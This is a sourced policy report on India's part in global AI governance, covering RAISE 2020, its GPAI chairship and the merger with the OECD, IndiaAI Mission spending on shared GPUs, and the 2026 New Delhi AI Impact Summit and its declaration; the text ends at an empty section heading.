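# India's role in global AI summits, from RAISE 2020 to the 2026 AI Impact Summit

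## RAISE 2020 and India's leadership of the Global Partnership on AI, 2020–2024

RAISE 2020 (Responsible AI for Social Empowerment) was an online summit on artificial intelligence that the Indian government held from 5 to 9 October 2020. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry) organised it with NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The Press Information Bureau's *RAISE- 2020 Summit* (2020) described it as a meeting on using AI for social transformation and inclusion in fields such as healthcare, farming and education. Prime Minister Narendra Modi used his opening speech to set out what he thought AI was for. India later led the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a body of governments and experts. The country also co-chaired the 2025 AI summit in Paris and hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026.

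### Modi's speech and the development-first framing

*Virtual Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Social Empowerment (RAISE 2020)* (Embassy of India, Bogotá, 2020) lists the summit's five themes: Responsible AI, Data, Collaboration, Ecosystem Development and Empowering a Billion+. The organisers hoped for a joint plan of action on health, education and skills, and also put ethics and privacy on the programme. More than 79,000 people from 147 countries took part, according to an official release that India Education Diary reprinted as *India startups leading movement on AI innovations to create solutions* (2020).

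Modi began his inaugural address at RAISE 2020 with Aadhaar, India's national digital identity system, and UPI, its digital payment system, which had made it possible to send cash directly to poor people (Embassy of India, Cairo, *Text of PM's address at the inauguration*, 2020). He presented AI as the next step. He wanted it to improve farming and healthcare, reduce traffic jams, help run sewage systems and energy grids, and strengthen disaster management. He said it could also translate between India's many languages and dialects and help officials deliver services promptly at people's doorsteps. A planned National Programme on AI would apply the technology to social problems.

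Modi thought first about how AI could be useful. He suggested, for example, that parents, teachers and friends observe every child from early childhood to adulthood and keep a record, which a system would use to produce an analytic report on the child's aptitudes. He expected this "human resource mapping" to bring lasting benefits to governments and businesses. He did not discuss who would hold the records or whether a child could refuse.

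Modi discussed risk in a few sentences near the end of his speech. He called algorithm transparency the key to trust and said accountability was equally important. He urged protection against the weaponisation of AI by non-state actors but did not address what states might do with it. He also wanted human intelligence to stay "a few steps ahead" of AI. He proposed no law, regulator or testing regime for any of this.

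This ordering of concerns fits the label *development-first framing*, the view that AI policy should start from access, public services and growth, with risk as one concern among several. It is an analyst's term that Indian officials do not use for themselves. Britain, by contrast, started with the dangers of the most capable models at its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

### GPAI and how India came to lead it

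GPAI is separate from the AI summit series, which consists of the intergovernmental summits at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). GPAI is a standing organisation with members, a budget, a secretariat and its own summits. Its ministers met in New Delhi in December 2023 and July 2024, and its Council met there alongside the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 (GPAI, 2026). "The New Delhi declaration" on AI can therefore mean any of three texts.

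India joined GPAI on 15 June 2020, nearly four months before RAISE, by signing the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) with thirteen other countries and the European Union. The signatories promised to support AI consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms and "our shared democratic values". They took these commitments from the 2019 Recommendation on AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of whose members are rich democracies. At RAISE, Modi used none of the statement's three phrases and spoke about AI in terms of services instead.

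Canada and France proposed GPAI. They wanted an expert panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to Brookings's *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). The United States stayed out at first but joined in 2020, partly to build a coalition that would isolate China, and it pressed for the OECD to host the secretariat.

GPAI was more modest than a climate panel for AI. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), members took on no legal obligations, excluded national defence from their work and left high-level norms to other bodies. Experts ran applied projects in working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Publicly funded centres in Montreal and Paris supported them. A Council of all members had final authority and met once a year at ministerial level and three times a year at the level of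 officials. A Steering Committee of six governments and six experts sat between the Council and the working groups, with one government seat reserved for an emerging or developing country.

Three members led the Council in staggered one-year terms, as Incoming Support Chair, Lead Chair and Outgoing Support Chair. The Lead Chair ran the meetings, normally hosted the annual summit and spoke for the membership. The Incoming Support Chair could propose the themes that experts would work on the following year.

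India stood for this three-year sequence in 2022 and won more than two-thirds of first-preference votes, according to the government's own account in Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. GPAI's terms of reference, adopted that November, require only a simple majority. ETV Bharat reported that Canada, which was one of the two countries that conceived GPAI, and the United States came next and took two other government seats on the Steering Committee.

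GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) named Japan as the 2023 Lead Chair and India as "Lead Chair for 2024". ETV Bharat had reported that India would take over as chair earlier, around the Tokyo meeting of November 2022, with a symbolic handover from France, but Japan took over instead. *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, recorded the decision that Japan would chair GPAI for one year from that month. India became Incoming Support Chair, and the Indian prime minister's office still described it as the "current incoming Support Chair" before the 2023 summit, in PMINDIA's *PM to inaugurate the annual Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) summit* (2023).

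India therefore hosted the December 2023 summit as incoming chair, before its year as Lead Chair. However, Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official, told the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2023) that a new Lead Chair hosts its summit on the first day of its term. By that practice, India's term began with the summit, but the ministers still called India the incoming chair on the second day. India's term had ended by December 2024, when Serbia and Slovakia co-chaired the Belgrade summit, at which GPAI (2024) adopted a further declaration.

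### The GPAI 2023 declaration

The New Delhi summit ran from 12 to 14 December 2023 and drew more than 22,000 people, over 15,000 of them online, according to the official account in India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023). Modi called for a global framework for the ethical use of AI. He also named agriculture, healthcare and education as the fields where AI should spread, much as he had three years earlier. Ministers adopted their declaration on the second day.

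India's influence is clearest in the paragraph on resources. Ministers backed India's plan to use its year as chair to promote projects on "equitable access" to the computing power, varied and high-quality datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds that AI research needs. Even a skilled research group cannot train or test a large model without enough computing power. But the commitment was weak, because ministers supported only India's "intention" to promote such projects, within intellectual property and data protection law, and attached no money, machines or deadline to it.

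Agriculture fared better, becoming a new thematic priority for GPAI as a whole. Ministers wanted AI that raises farm output, helps farmers cope with drought and flooding, improves soil and includes workers along the supply chain. There was a recent precedent for adding a theme. *GPAIサミット2022結果概要*, the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary of the Tokyo summit, notes that Japan had added a resilient society a year earlier, alongside existing priorities on climate, health and human rights. India presumably got farming into the text through the incoming chair's right to propose themes.

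In the GPAI 2023 declaration, ministers supported building up skills, infrastructure and risk management in low- and middle-income countries, and promised to seek a more diverse membership, particularly from those countries. GPAI had 29 members at the time, having admitted Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye in 2022.

The declaration also kept the older language. Near the top, ministers reaffirmed the OECD values, "rooted in democratic values and human rights", along with privacy and data protection. They committed themselves to "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" through rules and standards in their own jurisdictions, "as appropriate". The risks they listed were disinformation, unemployment, opaque or unfair systems, breaches of intellectual property and personal data, and threats to human rights and democratic values. This list is longer than Modi's at RAISE but omits his concern about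 armed non-state groups. India had added its own priorities while again accepting the foundations that others laid in 2019 and 2020.

The ministers also reaffirmed their dedication to strengthening GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and wanted it to become a "nodal initiative" in global cooperation on AI. In the same paragraph, they listed the OECD, along with the G7, the G20 and UNESCO, among the other forums with which GPAI should engage.

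### The partnership with the OECD

Seven months later GPAI merged its work with the OECD's. According to a June 2024 concept note from the GPAI secretariat, circulated to ministers for approval, the OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023 (GPAI, 2024). Talks on a replacement failed that year. Members extended the agreement to 30 June 2024 and, on the chair's proposal, set up a working group to find a permanent arrangement. So when ministers affirmed GPAI's independence in New Delhi, they already knew that its secretariat had no permanent host.

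The working group began with 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024, and produced two options. GPAI could keep its existing structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. Officials chose the second on 7 March. They spent the spring on the details, including one member's request for clearer wording on equality between members and control of the budget. Ministers had until 28 June to comment on the final draft, and those who did not reply were counted as agreeing.

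The New Delhi meeting of 3–4 July thus announced a settlement that officials had already worked out. In the declaration that GPAI (2024) adopted there, the GPAI 2024 declaration, ministers presented "a renewed vision for GPAI through an integrated partnership with the OECD". The main changes, set out in the terms of reference of 2022 and the concept note of 2024, were these:

| | Before July 2024 | After July 2024 |
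|---|---|---|
| Members | 28 countries and the EU | All OECD and GPAI countries, 44 in total |
| Decisions | Two-thirds vote if a member objects | Consensus |
| Leadership | Elected Lead Chair with two support chairs | Chair or co-chairs, designated each year by consensus |
| Experts | GPAI's own expert group, with three-year terms | One community shared with the OECD's expert network, with no time limits |
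| Secretariat | Hosted by the OECD, with GPAI a separate entity | At the OECD, under OECD rules of procedure |
| Annual fee | About €54,000 per member | €20,000 for members outside the OECD's core budget |

Since the move to consensus, a majority can no longer overrule India, but India also cannot join a majority to overrule another member. The change is largest for new applicants. Under the old rules, blocking an admission took at least ten of GPAI's 29 members, if all of them voted, but after the merger it took only one.

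The expert centres in Montreal and Paris kept their role, now alongside one in Tokyo. Each received a seat on the new Steering Group, which prepares proposals but takes no decisions. The centres and individual experts could still run projects outside the agreed programme, under a separate "affiliated" brand and without money from the joint budget.

Ministers also wrote more about risk than they had in December. They named safety and security, malicious use, the wellbeing of children, environmental damage and widening digital divides, and they singled out advanced AI systems. The GPAI 2024 declaration contains nothing on shared computing or agriculture, India's two signature topics of 2023. A session at the same event covered Collaborative AI, the project through which India had hoped to widen access to resources. The summit report from GPAI (2024) describes the session's result as a discussion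 of "mechanisms to overcome the global AI divide".

### Whether GPAI kept its independence

The Indian government treated the merger as a success. The Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024) presented the consensus as proof of India's leadership in the global AI debate. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, called it a significant achievement for GPAI. Both assessments come from the host government, but there is a serious argument for them.

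Brookings argued that the centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw nearly all of GPAI's substantive work, so other members felt that the two founders were in control. Staff turned over quickly, and funding was unreliable because governments find it hard to pay into another government's research centre. Experts had joined to shape policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that they supply practical tools. On this account, the merger gave GPAI a steady budget and a direct route into OECD policymaking, which made the promise of 2023 achievable.

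India also gained an equal place in the OECD's work on AI at a lower fee, as did Argentina, Brazil, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, the five other GPAI countries outside the OECD. The GPAI concept note defines "equal footing" as no distinction between members in any aspect of the partnership, and it allows the partnership to decide its own working methods by consensus. Later practice supports this to some degree, since Serbia co-chaired the Belgrade summit and Singapore co-chaired the Council meeting of February 2026.

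The argument for the opposite view is based on the texts. Until 2024 every GPAI publication had to carry a notice that GPAI was "a separate entity from the OECD". Approved work now appears under the GPAI and OECD logos on an OECD-hosted page. The partnership approves its own budget, but only as part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD members adopt. India is not an OECD member and takes no part in adopting it. The working group had also offered the option of a secretariat outside the OECD, which would have kept the partnership separate, but members rejected it.

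The ministers' wording in July suggests the same. They "reaffirm" their commitment to a diverse membership but only "recognise" the 2023 declaration, "where we stated our dedication" to an independent identity.

GPAI gave up its independence fairly openly, if independence meant being a separate institution with its own rules. The better defence of the merger is that a separate GPAI had no workable arrangements left, and that an equal seat inside the OECD's AI work was worth more to India than chairing a weak body outside it. This is plausible, but Brookings made its case only two months after the merger, and the rejected option was never tried.

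The pledge that ministers did reaffirm has gone less well. The merger brought in sixteen countries, all of them already OECD members and none from Africa or Asia. This raised the total from 28 countries to 44, while the number from outside the OECD stayed at six. OECD (2024) announced at the time that the partnership aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies. The partnership's page *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 countries and the EU. The two newcomers, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are both high-income. The projects that ministers discussed in February 2026 still included some of India's 2023 themes, namely agriculture and computing, the latter in the form of live data on how much capacity exists.

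## The IndiaAI Mission and the Paris summit, 2024–2025

India's GPAI project on access to computing had no funding. The government did decide to spend money at home, but more than three years after RAISE.

When Modi promised a National Programme on AI at RAISE, the government had already announced it in the interim budget of February 2019, and NITI Aayog and the IT ministry had then argued over which should run it. A handful of separate projects followed. The ministry opened an information portal, INDIAai, in May 2020 and ran AI courses for school pupils. AIRAWAT, a supercomputer in Pune that the government built under the programme, ranked 75th on the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines in 2023. Bhashini, a government translation service for Indian languages, came closest to what Modi had described at RAISE, but it belonged to a separate language mission. In October 2023 expert groups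 working for the ministry published plans for a much larger programme, and on 7 March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission.

### What the Mission pays for

The Mission has a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, about $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time (a crore is ten million). The IT ministry divided this among seven components, as it told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament:

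| Component | Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Cheap access to processors | 4,563.36 | 44% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19% |
| Startup Financing | Risk capital | 1,942.50 | 19% |
| FutureSkills | Scholarships and teaching labs | 882.94 | 9% |
| Application Development | AI for public-sector problems | 689.05 | 7% |
| Datasets Platform | Usable public data | 199.55 | 2% |
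| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety and ethics tools | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The last 1% belongs to none of the seven. Computing receives more than 200 rupees for every rupee that goes to safety.

The cabinet wanted the Mission to secure India's "tech sovereignty" and to show the world how AI can serve social good, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* (2024). The first aim concerns AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on, and the second came directly from RAISE. The ministry's targets serve both aims. They include at least 10,000 processors, 15 to 20 Indian models, 25 applied projects for public services, finance for 1,050 startups and an AI safety institute, as reproduced in *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026) by parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology.

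### How the shared computing works

Most of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run AI models, belong to private companies. The government sets a low price for time on them and pays part of the bill.

Suppliers bid to provide each type of GPU. The lowest bidder sets the price and joins the scheme, and the others may join if they match it, according to the ministry's e-governance division (NeGD, 2025). Companies that join stay on the approved list for 36 months. Early bids were well below market rates. For example, Jio Platforms, part of the Reliance group, offered one AMD chip at ₹210 an hour when the market price was ₹378, according to a table from the government's press office, PIB. Fourteen companies had won places by October 2026, including Tata Communications and the data centre firm Yotta (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to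 offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026).

Users then register on a government portal. Under rules from IndiaAI, the ministry division that runs the Mission, researchers need an h-index of at least five (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a sufficiently prominent journal. Startups need official recognition and experience in AI. Students, small businesses and government bodies can also apply.

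Each applicant submits a project proposal with an estimated bill. The portal automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour), and a committee decides on larger ones once a month. Successful applicants must start within 30 days. The subsidy normally covers up to 40%, and they pay the supplier the rest. Companies training foundation models, the large general models that others build applications on, can get 100%, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

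In March 2026, the official price for a startup renting a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips for 25 days was ₹1,224 an hour, according to IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*.

- **Size of the request:** 8 chips × 600 hours = 4,800 GPU-hours, just under the limit for automatic approval.
- **Full price:** 600 hours × ₹1,224 = ₹734,400.
- **State's share at 40%:** ₹293,760.
- **Startup's share:** ₹440,640, or about ₹92 per GPU-hour.

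This is well above the "about Rs 65 an hour" that *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) and other sources give as the scheme's price. The lower figure is close to what remains after taking 40% off the average winning bid of ₹115, an average that includes much weaker chips. Under lowest-bid pricing, eight H200 chips also cost less than eight H100s, at ₹1,125 an hour, even though the H200 is newer and has more memory.

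### Processors offered and money spent

The number of GPUs on offer quickly passed the target. The first bidding round covered 18,693, although the ministry told the Rajya Sabha (2025) in March 2025 that suppliers had offered 14,517 at the lowest-bid prices. The total passed 34,000 that May, according to PIB, and was above 38,000 by December. *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026) noted that the government announced another 20,000 in February 2026. These were slow to appear, since Sahdev still put the total at "more than 38,000" in August. In October the ministry was running a new bidding round for 10,000.

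*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, counted 15,114 GPUs in use in February 2026, out of about 40,000 on offer, and just over 300 users. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026) reports that the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours by August. 38,000 GPUs running continuously would use up those hours in about ten days. That is a small amount, even allowing for the long allocations to companies building foundation models, which the figure probably leaves out.

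Spending has lagged much further behind, as the parliamentary committee's figures show (in ₹ crore):

| Financial year | Ministry asked for | First budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026–27 | 2,000 | 1,000 | – | – |

By the end of 2025 the Mission had spent ₹276 crore, less than 3% of its budget, with more than a third of its five years gone. The ministry told the committee that the early work had gone into setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and that activity had since accelerated. ThePrint reported the committee's concern that the ministry could not persuade the finance ministry to give it the money it needed. The finance ministry had some reason to hesitate, because in 2024–25 the Mission used only 11% of a budget that had already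 shrunk by two-thirds.

The subsidy figures are easy to misread for the same reason. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) describes more than ₹1,100 crore of computing subsidy as "disbursed", with over 85% going to Indian generative models. The total is four times what the whole Mission had spent a few weeks earlier, so it cannot be money already paid. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists about ₹1,326 crore of subsidy as "allocated". The state presumably pays as users incur charges, so the subsidy for idle processors goes unspent.

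### Why the processors stand idle

A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell GPU time to customers abroad at commercial rates. It had also changed the terms of the new bidding round so that the state would buy five years of GPU time in advance and pass it on to applicants. This moves the risk of low demand from the suppliers to the public budget.

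Two weeks later, founders and investors described the opposite problem in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). They could not get GPUs quickly enough, and an engineering team might lose three months waiting for them. Sheetal Lalwani of the payments company Juspay said he had been promised chips in three to six months and would spend more on them if he could.

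Both accounts can be true. The founders were mostly talking about buying or reserving hardware on the commercial market, and some of them may not qualify for the state scheme. Startup recognition, for example, excludes firms that are more than ten years old or have had an annual turnover above ₹100 crore. Takshashila Institution suspected that slow approvals were putting users off, so that developers saved money but lost time. The government's remedy, buying more GPU time, does not speed up approvals. Takshashila proposed vouchers that developers could spend at any suitable cloud provider if they published the resulting models and datasets.

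Sahdev opposed all of the spending on computing. He argued that chips get cheaper without India's help and wear out within years, whereas nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages. The 2% share for datasets looks small for a programme that aims to serve speakers of those languages. His assumption about falling prices looked weaker by October, when the founder of a robotics company told Business Standard that prices for industrial-grade chips sometimes changed by a factor of two or three.

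### The state-backed models

The government chose 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. Sarvam AI has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the larger meets the Mission's target of 100 billion. Gnani.AI has built a speech-to-speech model, BharatGen has built a family of multilingual models, and Avataar AI has built a video generator.

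Takshashila Institution saw these models chiefly as a way for citizens to reach services in their own language, by voice or in writing, which is very close to what Modi asked for in 2020. They are not attempts at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The state may also get something back from its subsidy. In June 2026 it was preparing to take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam, in a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

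### How India handled risk at home

In March 2024, days before the cabinet approved the Mission, the IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before they offered under-tested AI models to the Indian public. This was much stricter than anything Modi had proposed at RAISE. Startup founders and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement within two weeks. It has since preferred research, voluntary measures and existing law.

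IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. It has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small office coordinates technical work by researchers at universities and other partners. The institute therefore does not need a large scientific staff, which its budget could hardly fund. The whole Safe and Trusted AI component has about $2.5 million for five years, whereas Britain gave the taskforce that became its own safety institute £100 million at the start.

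The Mission had already chosen eight safety projects in 2024, on subjects such as bias, auditing tools and "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of selected training data from a model. It added five in late 2025, including projects on deepfake detection, gender bias in agricultural models and security testing for language models. These are real problems in India, and universities can study them cheaply. But the projects have little to do with the dangers that led Britain to set up its institute, such as a frontier model helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control.

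The ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted them around seven principles it called sutras, a word the 2026 summit also used for its three themes. Under the principle of "innovation over restraint", India should prefer responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal. The committee recommended a governance group drawn from across government, a national database of AI incidents and a method for assessing risks specific to India. It saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage.

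It reasoned that Indian law already covers many of the harms. Criminal law and the Information Technology Act apply to deepfake impersonation, and the 2023 data protection act applies to companies that train models on personal data without a legal basis. A new statute might lock in definitions that soon go out of date and burden small companies with compliance costs. The government can also amend existing rules where it finds a gap, as it did in February 2026 when it required platforms to label AI-generated content.

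One objection to this approach is that most of these laws apply after someone has suffered harm, and none requires a developer to test a powerful model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Voluntary commitments do not fill that gap, because a company can drop them without penalty.

Relying on existing law may well suit a country that wants to spread AI quickly, but an important part of India's existing law was not yet working. The Data Protection Board, which is meant to enforce the 2023 act, spent nothing in 2024–25 or in the first nine months of 2025–26, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The government issued the detailed rules under the act only in November 2025 and gave companies up to 18 months to comply with most of them.

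### Bletchley and Seoul

India had joined the AI summit series before the Mission existed. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, represented India at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where it signed the declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks. Chandrasekhar warned against letting innovation get ahead of regulation, as he thought governments had done with social media, but two years later the IT ministry published guidelines that favoured "innovation over restraint".

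At the leaders' session of the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on cooperation in safety science. India adopted neither, but the next day it joined the broader ministerial statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. India was also absent when ten founding members, including the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes that November. India's lack of such an institute at the time only partly explains its absence, since Kenya took part without a long-established one.

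### Co-chairing the Paris summit

France invited India to co-chair the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. The role gave India a prominent platform, and Modi chaired the leaders' session with President Emmanuel Macron. As host, France did most of the organising. It set the five themes (public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance) and appointed the envoys who prepared them.

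Modi's main argument resembled the one in his RAISE speech. He said that AI could help millions of people by improving health, education and farming, and that governance should ensure access for everyone, especially in the Global South (developing and emerging economies). He offered India's digital public services and shared computing as models.

Modi said more about AI's problems than he had in 2020. He mentioned biased data, disinformation, deepfakes, energy use and the fear of losing jobs, and called for common global standards. To illustrate bias, he said that an AI asked to draw someone writing with their left hand would probably show them using their right, because right-handed people dominate the training data. He only briefly addressed the idea that machines might surpass human intelligence, answering that humans alone held the key to their future.

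About 60 countries and organisations, including India, China and the EU, backed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The first of its six priorities was wider access to AI to reduce digital divides. This matched what India had sought at GPAI, though France was also pushing for public-interest AI. Safety was part of another priority, along with openness, ethics and transparency. The signatories took on no binding duties. They also set no thresholds for dangerous models, although their ministers had promised in Seoul to work on them.

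The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, though it did sign other Paris agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The US government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The United States seems to have objected to international rules as such. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted governments to act faster on security risks.

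In his closing address on 11 February, Modi offered to host the next summit, and Macron welcomed the offer in their joint statement the next day. India had needed to win an election to lead GPAI, but the summit series had no membership, secretariat or voting rules, so the outgoing host's agreement was enough.

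## The AI Impact Summit and its declaration, February 2026

India chose to hold a much bigger summit than previous hosts had. About 100 people attended the Bletchley Park summit and more than 1,000 attended the one in Paris (Alanoca and Okolo, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, 2026). The AI Impact Summit, held at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the first in the series to admit people without an invitation, and hundreds of thousands came.

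### How the summit was organised

The programme had three themes, or sutras: People, Planet and Progress. Under these themes, seven working groups, or chakras, covered human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. The groups prepared principles, guides and shared online projects, and the AI Impact declaration has one pillar for each group.

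In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission and one of the summit's lead organisers, said India wanted countries to discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation. India also wanted developing countries to get better access to computing, data and algorithms, and hoped to present itself as "the service provider for AI for the whole world".

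The summit's public part was an expo with more than 300 exhibitors. The organisers also scheduled over 500 sessions with 3,250 speakers, according to South First's *Confusion, poor management and theft mark the first day* (2026). National leaders spoke at a plenary on 19 February, and that evening company heads met government leaders at a roundtable on investment, research and the use of AI. Delegations came from more than 100 countries, 22 of them led by a head of state or government. President Macron and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis of Google.

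Attendance estimates differ by a factor of two. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives 300,000, while *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, gives about 600,000. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said more than 70,000 people attended on the first day, according to The Pioneer's *Minister apologises for summit chaos*. Six days at that rate would make 420,000 entries, and some visitors must have come more than once, so the higher figure is probably a count of visits rather than people.

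### The open event and the complaints

S. Krishnan of the IT ministry told Brookings that the government had tried to democratise the summit and give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Brookings also described thousands of excited young engineers in the crowd.

On the first day, security staff cleared exhibitors out of the hall around midday without warning because Modi was coming, and the gates stayed shut until about 6 p.m., according to Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026). One woman spent three hours in traffic and two more in a queue. Many visitors complained of a "VIP culture", and someone stole a startup's devices from its stand during the clearance. Vaishnaw apologised the next day. Later in the week, the organisers told Galgotias University to leave the expo after its representative presented a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree as the university's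 own work.

Brookings called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The Indian government announced infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani made the largest pledges, of $110 billion over seven years and $100 billion by 2035 respectively. In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) argued that attracting such investment was the summit's real purpose, as it had been for France. He thought India had defined democratisation too narrowly, as access to data and computing for domestic companies, and had left little room for privacy, discrimination or the question of who profits from AI.

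Critics also objected that governments had a plenary and companies a roundtable, but civil society had no comparable platform. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, welcomed the summit's openness but pointed out that civil society groups were missing from the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. According to Alanoca and Okolo, she was speaking on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day. She added that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

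India set aside a day for closed meetings between governments and companies. Earlier hosts had done the same, as the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noted before the summit. India had promised a more democratic event, and it admitted far more people than earlier hosts had, but this gave them no say in what the leaders discussed or signed.

### The declaration, pillar by pillar

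The AI Impact declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), begins with a Sanskrit motto meaning "welfare for all, happiness of all". Signatories promise to build a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty". The verbs in the seven pillars that follow matter because, in a diplomatic text, to "recognize" something is to accept that it is true or important, while to "take note of" it is only to acknowledge that it exists, without approving of it.

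| Pillar | Signatories "recognize" | Signatories "take note of" |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | The importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get | The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | – | The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | The importance of security, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation; the development of the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools, and its guidance note | – |
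| Science | That better research infrastructure can spread the use of AI in science | A network of AI-for-science institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | The importance of working together on adoption | The development of a platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | – | Principles for reskilling workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources; that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us" | A guide to resilient AI infrastructure |

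Vaishnaw told reporters that the democratisation of AI resources "has been accepted by all", according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Signatories did accept the general aim, but they only took note of the Charter meant to put it into practice. The declaration used warmer language for the Trusted AI Commons, which deals with testing and security, even though access was India's main cause.

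Energy is the only subject on which signatories expected a summit document to guide their own conduct, and even those principles are voluntary. The declaration is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. It commits no money, sets no deadline, and creates no body to check what anyone does afterwards.

### Who endorsed it

Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the government announced 88 endorsements on 21 February, which Vaishnaw said came from 86 countries and two international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91. The foreign ministry's list now also includes Colombia and has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and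 the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Singh and colleagues at one point give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

The Paris statement had 60 signatories in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The New Delhi list includes China, Russia and every G7 member, as well as enemies such as Russia and Ukraine, or Iran and Israel. Twelve African countries signed, compared with seven in Paris, but Nigeria and South Africa, which both signed in Paris, did not. The African Union Commission is also missing. These absences are notable because India held the summit in the name of the Global South.

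### Safety, frontier AI, inclusion and human rights

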